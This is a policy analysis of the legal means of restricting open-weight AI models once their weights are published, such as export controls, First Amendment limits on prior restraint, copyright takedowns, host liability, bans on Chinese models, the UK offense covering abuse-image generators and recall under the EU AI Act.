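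A threshold based on training compute also misses some models that now matter. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token, so its main training would have needed about 417 trillion tokens to pass 10^26 operations. Z.ai reported training GLM-5, an earlier model of about the same size, on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 7 × 10^24 operations.

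The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply, so there is no record of how well a control on weights works.

The Commerce Department could exclude the weights of dangerous models from the exemption for published material. It already excludes files that are ready to use in a 3D printer to make certain gun parts, which stay under export control even after someone posts them online. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

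### Whether a court would allow a ban on publishing

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment. The closest precedent for weights is from 1979, when a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author, Howard Morland, said he had used only public sources. Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would limit the magazine's freedom for a time, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had made much the same argument about wilderness and forests in 1974.

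The order lasted about six months. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The order was equivalent to withholding a model, with a catch-up time of six months. If a court barred a developer from publishing weights, the government could no longer argue that the order prevented the harm once another developer published an equally capable model.

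*The Progressive* wanted to print an article, which is plainly speech. Whether weights are speech is a harder question, and the nearest comparison is computer code. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, publish an encryption program. A district court sided with him and held that source code, which people can read, is speech, according to a Lawfare article on the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but added that the government has more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

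Programmers exchange ideas by reading source code, but a person can learn little from reading a model's 753 billion weights, which suggests that weights are closer to a machine than to an article. But Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that a company's choices of training data, objectives and guardrails are editorial control protected by the Constitution. He is mainly defending what models produce, though the weights encode those choices. Researchers also study weights directly, using software, to find out how a model works.

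In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. These could resemble the protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof.

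Vagle's advice is more attractive because publishing weights is irreversible. If a court suspended a badly drafted licensing law for even a day, a developer could publish the weights during the suspension, and no later appeal would bring them back. But the protections also limit what a license can do, because useful tests of a model can take months, and an official who has to prove the danger within a few weeks will sometimes have to let a hazardous model through.

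The government might find restrictions on publication easier to defend in court if it relied on export law. Cremean (2026), a law review article, argues that courts will uphold agencies' decisions about exports. The 3D-printed gun cases partly support this. In 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take down its files for a plastic pistol. An appeals court refused in 2016 to let the group repost them while it challenged the order, mainly because of the risk to national security. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and won an order blocking it.

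People had downloaded the pistol files about 100,000 times in the first two days, and copies soon appeared on file-sharing sites. Lawyers spent years arguing over who could lawfully host files that anyone could already find. A takedown order issued two days after a hazardous model's publication would be similarly late.

### Copyright notices and the liability of hosts

Anyone who wants a published copy removed has to give the host a reason to act. Meta relied on copyright when it tried to suppress LLaMA, but no American court seems to have settled whether copyright covers model weights. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and a training program sets the individual weights. A developer could argue that people chose the data and the design.

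A weak copyright claim can still get material removed for a while. A host that promptly removes material after receiving a notice keeps its legal protection against copyright claims, so it has little reason to check whether the claim is valid. This changes once the uploader objects, as the owner of the llama-dl repository did.

The larger limitation is that only the copyright owner or its agent can send the notice. A developer can send one if its model leaks. But when the developer released the model on purpose, as with GLM-5.3, a government or a worried researcher cannot send one because they have no copyright in the model. Copyright owners in the training data might have a claim, but European courts have disagreed on this. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that a model that had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the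 image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it.

A government can also make hosts liable for what their users upload. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a website from most civil claims over users' content, though not from federal criminal law. Congress narrowed the practical effect of that protection in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, sexual images made or shared without consent. The duty applies only to the images, so a hub can leave up the LoRA that produced them.

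In the European Union, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it has to act quickly once it knows. A precise notice can give it that knowledge. But the content must be illegal, and no general EU law prohibits sharing a capable language model without refusals. A host may also respond to legal risk by leaving a country, as Civitai did in July 2025 when it blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burdens of the Online Safety Act. The block hid thousands of lawful models, as well as the abusive ones, from people in the UK who didn't disguise their location.

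### Which chokepoints export law can reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work afterwards, though only at the right chokepoints. The main possible chokepoints differ in how firmly American law covers them and in how much they matter to someone who already has a copy of the weights.

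| Chokepoint | Reach of US export law | Effect on an existing copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are still private | Commerce can require a license | None |
| Weights on a public hub | Exempt as published | None |
| Access to a hosted model | Unsettled | None |
| Sales of advanced chips | Licenses required for many destinations | Fewer places to run a large model |
| Chips for rent in other countries | New rules since November 2026 | Harder to rent anonymously |

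The doubt about hosted models comes from the directive that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department used a letter telling one company that it needed a license. It was an open question whether a provider "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets an answer. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the directive exceeded the government's legal authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the government is right that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, an American host running GLM-5.3 might also be exporting to its foreign customers, even though the weights themselves are exempt. The government could then restrict access to a published model through the host.

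The legal basis for controlling access to rented chips is stronger. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that on November 16 the administration issued a rule requiring overseas data centers that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify their end users. The administration also added licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where it saw a higher risk of diversion.

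The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train their best models. Training such a model takes thousands of chips, but running a copy of GLM-5.3 takes only five or ten. Chip controls are therefore more useful for lengthening the catch-up time than for suppressing a model that is already public, and in that sense they support withholding.

### Measures against Chinese models

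The American debate about restricting open-weight models has mostly concerned the models' country of origin. In July, officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models but not ban the models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an article based on reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had also looked at putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, its list of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply. Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that by late August the White House was considering an outright ban on Chinese open models.

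The Entity List is a poor tool for suppressing a published model because it restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Commerce added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. The listing did not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face in August 2026, or Americans from downloading it. A closer precedent for a ban is Commerce's 2024 decision to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Commerce did not penalize people who kept using the software, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates. A similar ban would have less effect on models people had already downloaded, because those keep working without updates.

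Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned against restrictions on open models. MacCarthy credits them with helping to secure the exemption from the August tests, but thinks the campaign went too far, because one can oppose a ban without opposing safety checks. His *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also argued for mandatory testing of all models. Some other objections concern trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replied that switching to a cheaper model is part of competition, and that the more plausible complaint is about dumping, the sale of goods below cost to damage a rival industry.

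Sanctions may be a reasonable response to copying or dumping, but they are poorly suited to controlling hazardous weights. A ban on Chinese models would cover a harmless translation model from Alibaba but not a dangerous model from an American company.

No general ban had followed by October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two narrower proposals in Congress. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. The Senate's annual defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies. The bill's definition of a derivative includes models fine-tuned, distilled, quantized or merged from a restricted one, so renaming or compressing a model would not exempt it.

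A government can enforce procurement limits without searching private computers. A contractor that falsely promises not to use a restricted model risks losing its contract and being sued for fraud, and an employee who reports the lie can receive part of the money recovered. But these limits apply only to government suppliers, who are rarely the people likely to misuse a hazardous model.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on November 20, found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. Its recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models are running. The foreword compares the situation to the case of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese telecommunications companies whose equipment took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A model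 is probably cheaper to replace than a cell tower, but it is harder to find because it may be running inside a supplier's software without the customer knowing.

### A ban on the file itself

The UK government has gone further for one type of model. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", punishable by up to five years in prison. The term covers programs and other electronic information that someone has made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. A LoRA, which is a small add-on file, counts as electronic information, so the offense can apply to the LoRA alone, even if its owner has never produced an image.

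The definition depends on what the file is for. A general image model doesn't qualify merely because it could produce such images, but a derivative trained to produce them does. This works for these derivatives because many of their makers advertise the use. It would work less well for language models and cyberattacks, because the maker of an abliterated model can say, often truthfully, that it is for security research.

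A ban on possession also covers people who are trying to reduce the harm. A developer may have to create abuse images to find out whether its model can produce them. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment that would let authorized developers and child-protection groups carry out such tests. A ban on models that help with biological weapons would need a similar exception from the start so that a safety institute could keep a copy to study.

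The United States would find it harder to copy the UK offense. The Supreme Court allows states to punish possession of images of real abused children, but in 2002 it struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images that were not obscene. In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but let charges of producing and distributing them proceed. Federal law on weapons of mass destruction is also narrower, punishing people who distribute instructions for such a weapon only if they intend or know that someone will use them for a crime. Few uploaders of a general model intend that, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the others knew.

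### What "recall" means for downloaded weights

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce the model's risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

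The act exempts many open-weight models from its documentation duties, but not those with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. It might need to do so for a model like GLM-5.3, which falls below the threshold if the earlier estimate of roughly 7 × 10^24 operations is about right.

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning finished products, rather than for models. Withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Recalling a hosted model is simple, as when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update.

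Once weights have been downloaded, a provider could delete its official pages, ask hubs to remove mirrors, warn known business users and offer a safer replacement, but it could not disable the copies. Since a recall is defined by what a measure aims to achieve, the provider might fully comply with one while thousands of copies stayed in use. How the Commission would judge this is unknown, but it has no obvious reason to fine a company for not disabling copies it cannot control. The threat of a fine may have more effect before publication, when the provider can still decide to host the model instead of releasing its weights.

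The rules also leave a gap for modified versions of a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Abliteration and LoRA training use a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could order Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, but it usually could not order the person who stripped the model's refusals to recall the stripped version, because that person would not count as a provider.

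### What takedowns and bans add to each other

Takedowns support a ban partly by giving notice. When a hub replaces a model's page with a statement that the model is illegal, people who didn't know find out. Some will delete their copies, especially if they work for a company or a university. Someone who uploads the file again can no longer plausibly claim ignorance, which matters because many offenses require proof that the accused knew what the file was.

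They also turn a ban into instructions that companies can follow. Few firms will study the capabilities of every model on their servers, but most can block a list of files and names. MacCarthy expects this to be enough to push banned models underground, where ordinary companies and users would find them unattractive. He points out that a US ban could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

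The American law against TikTok shows how strongly firms can react to the threat of fines. It set fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies but did not punish users. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 and kept it out of their stores for almost four weeks, even though President Trump had ordered the government not to enforce the law. TikTok could also shut the app off for existing users, as it briefly did, because the app depends on servers, but nobody can shut off downloaded weights in this way.

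Hubs also hold evidence, since their records can show which account uploaded a banned model, when, and from what internet address. If a hub deletes the account along with the file, investigators may be unable to trace the uploader. Lawmakers could require hubs to keep these records for a fixed period, as American law already requires companies to do for a year after they report child sexual abuse material. Proving that a derivative came from a banned model is harder, and a criminal court needs much stronger proof of this than the reasonable suspicion on which a hub can act.

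A ban allows takedowns that copyright does not. It applies even when the developer wants the model to stay online, and an uploader cannot reverse a takedown by filing a counter-notice. It can also cover every equivalent model, as the broad takedowns in the 60-month calculation did.

The effect can be estimated roughly. Let s be the share of a model's use that passes through companies within the law's reach, c the share of those companies that comply, weighted by use, and m the share of refused users who find another way. The share of use that the ban prevents is:

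f = s × c × (1 − m)

If s is 80 percent, c is 90 percent and m is 50 percent, the ban prevents 36 percent of use. Over the full 60 months, it would avoid 21.6 units of harm from a volume hazard, or about 13 if legislators took two years to pass it. Even the lower figure is well above the 4 units avoided by withholding with a catch-up time of four months. All three shares are guesses. Researchers know least about m, which depends heavily on the model's size.

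Speed therefore matters a great deal, and a ban that names particular companies or models always starts late. The UK offense avoids this delay because it describes a kind of file in advance, so a hub can remove a new example on the day it appears. A law on biological or cyber models could work similarly if it specified which test results make a model illegal and let an official issue an emergency order that a court would review soon afterwards.

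Foreign hosts remain a problem for any national law, and MacCarthy regards them as the real difficulty. He hopes for cooperation with China, which in August had not decided how to balance openness against control, according to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. MacCarthy thinks the United States would have more leverage if it made safety testing a condition of market access for both open and closed models.

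Neither a ban nor a takedown does much to reduce a threshold hazard once a capable attacker has a private copy. Someone planning a biological attack already risks life in prison, so a few more years for possessing a model will hardly deter them. A possession offense would still let the police arrest that person if they found the file before the attack.
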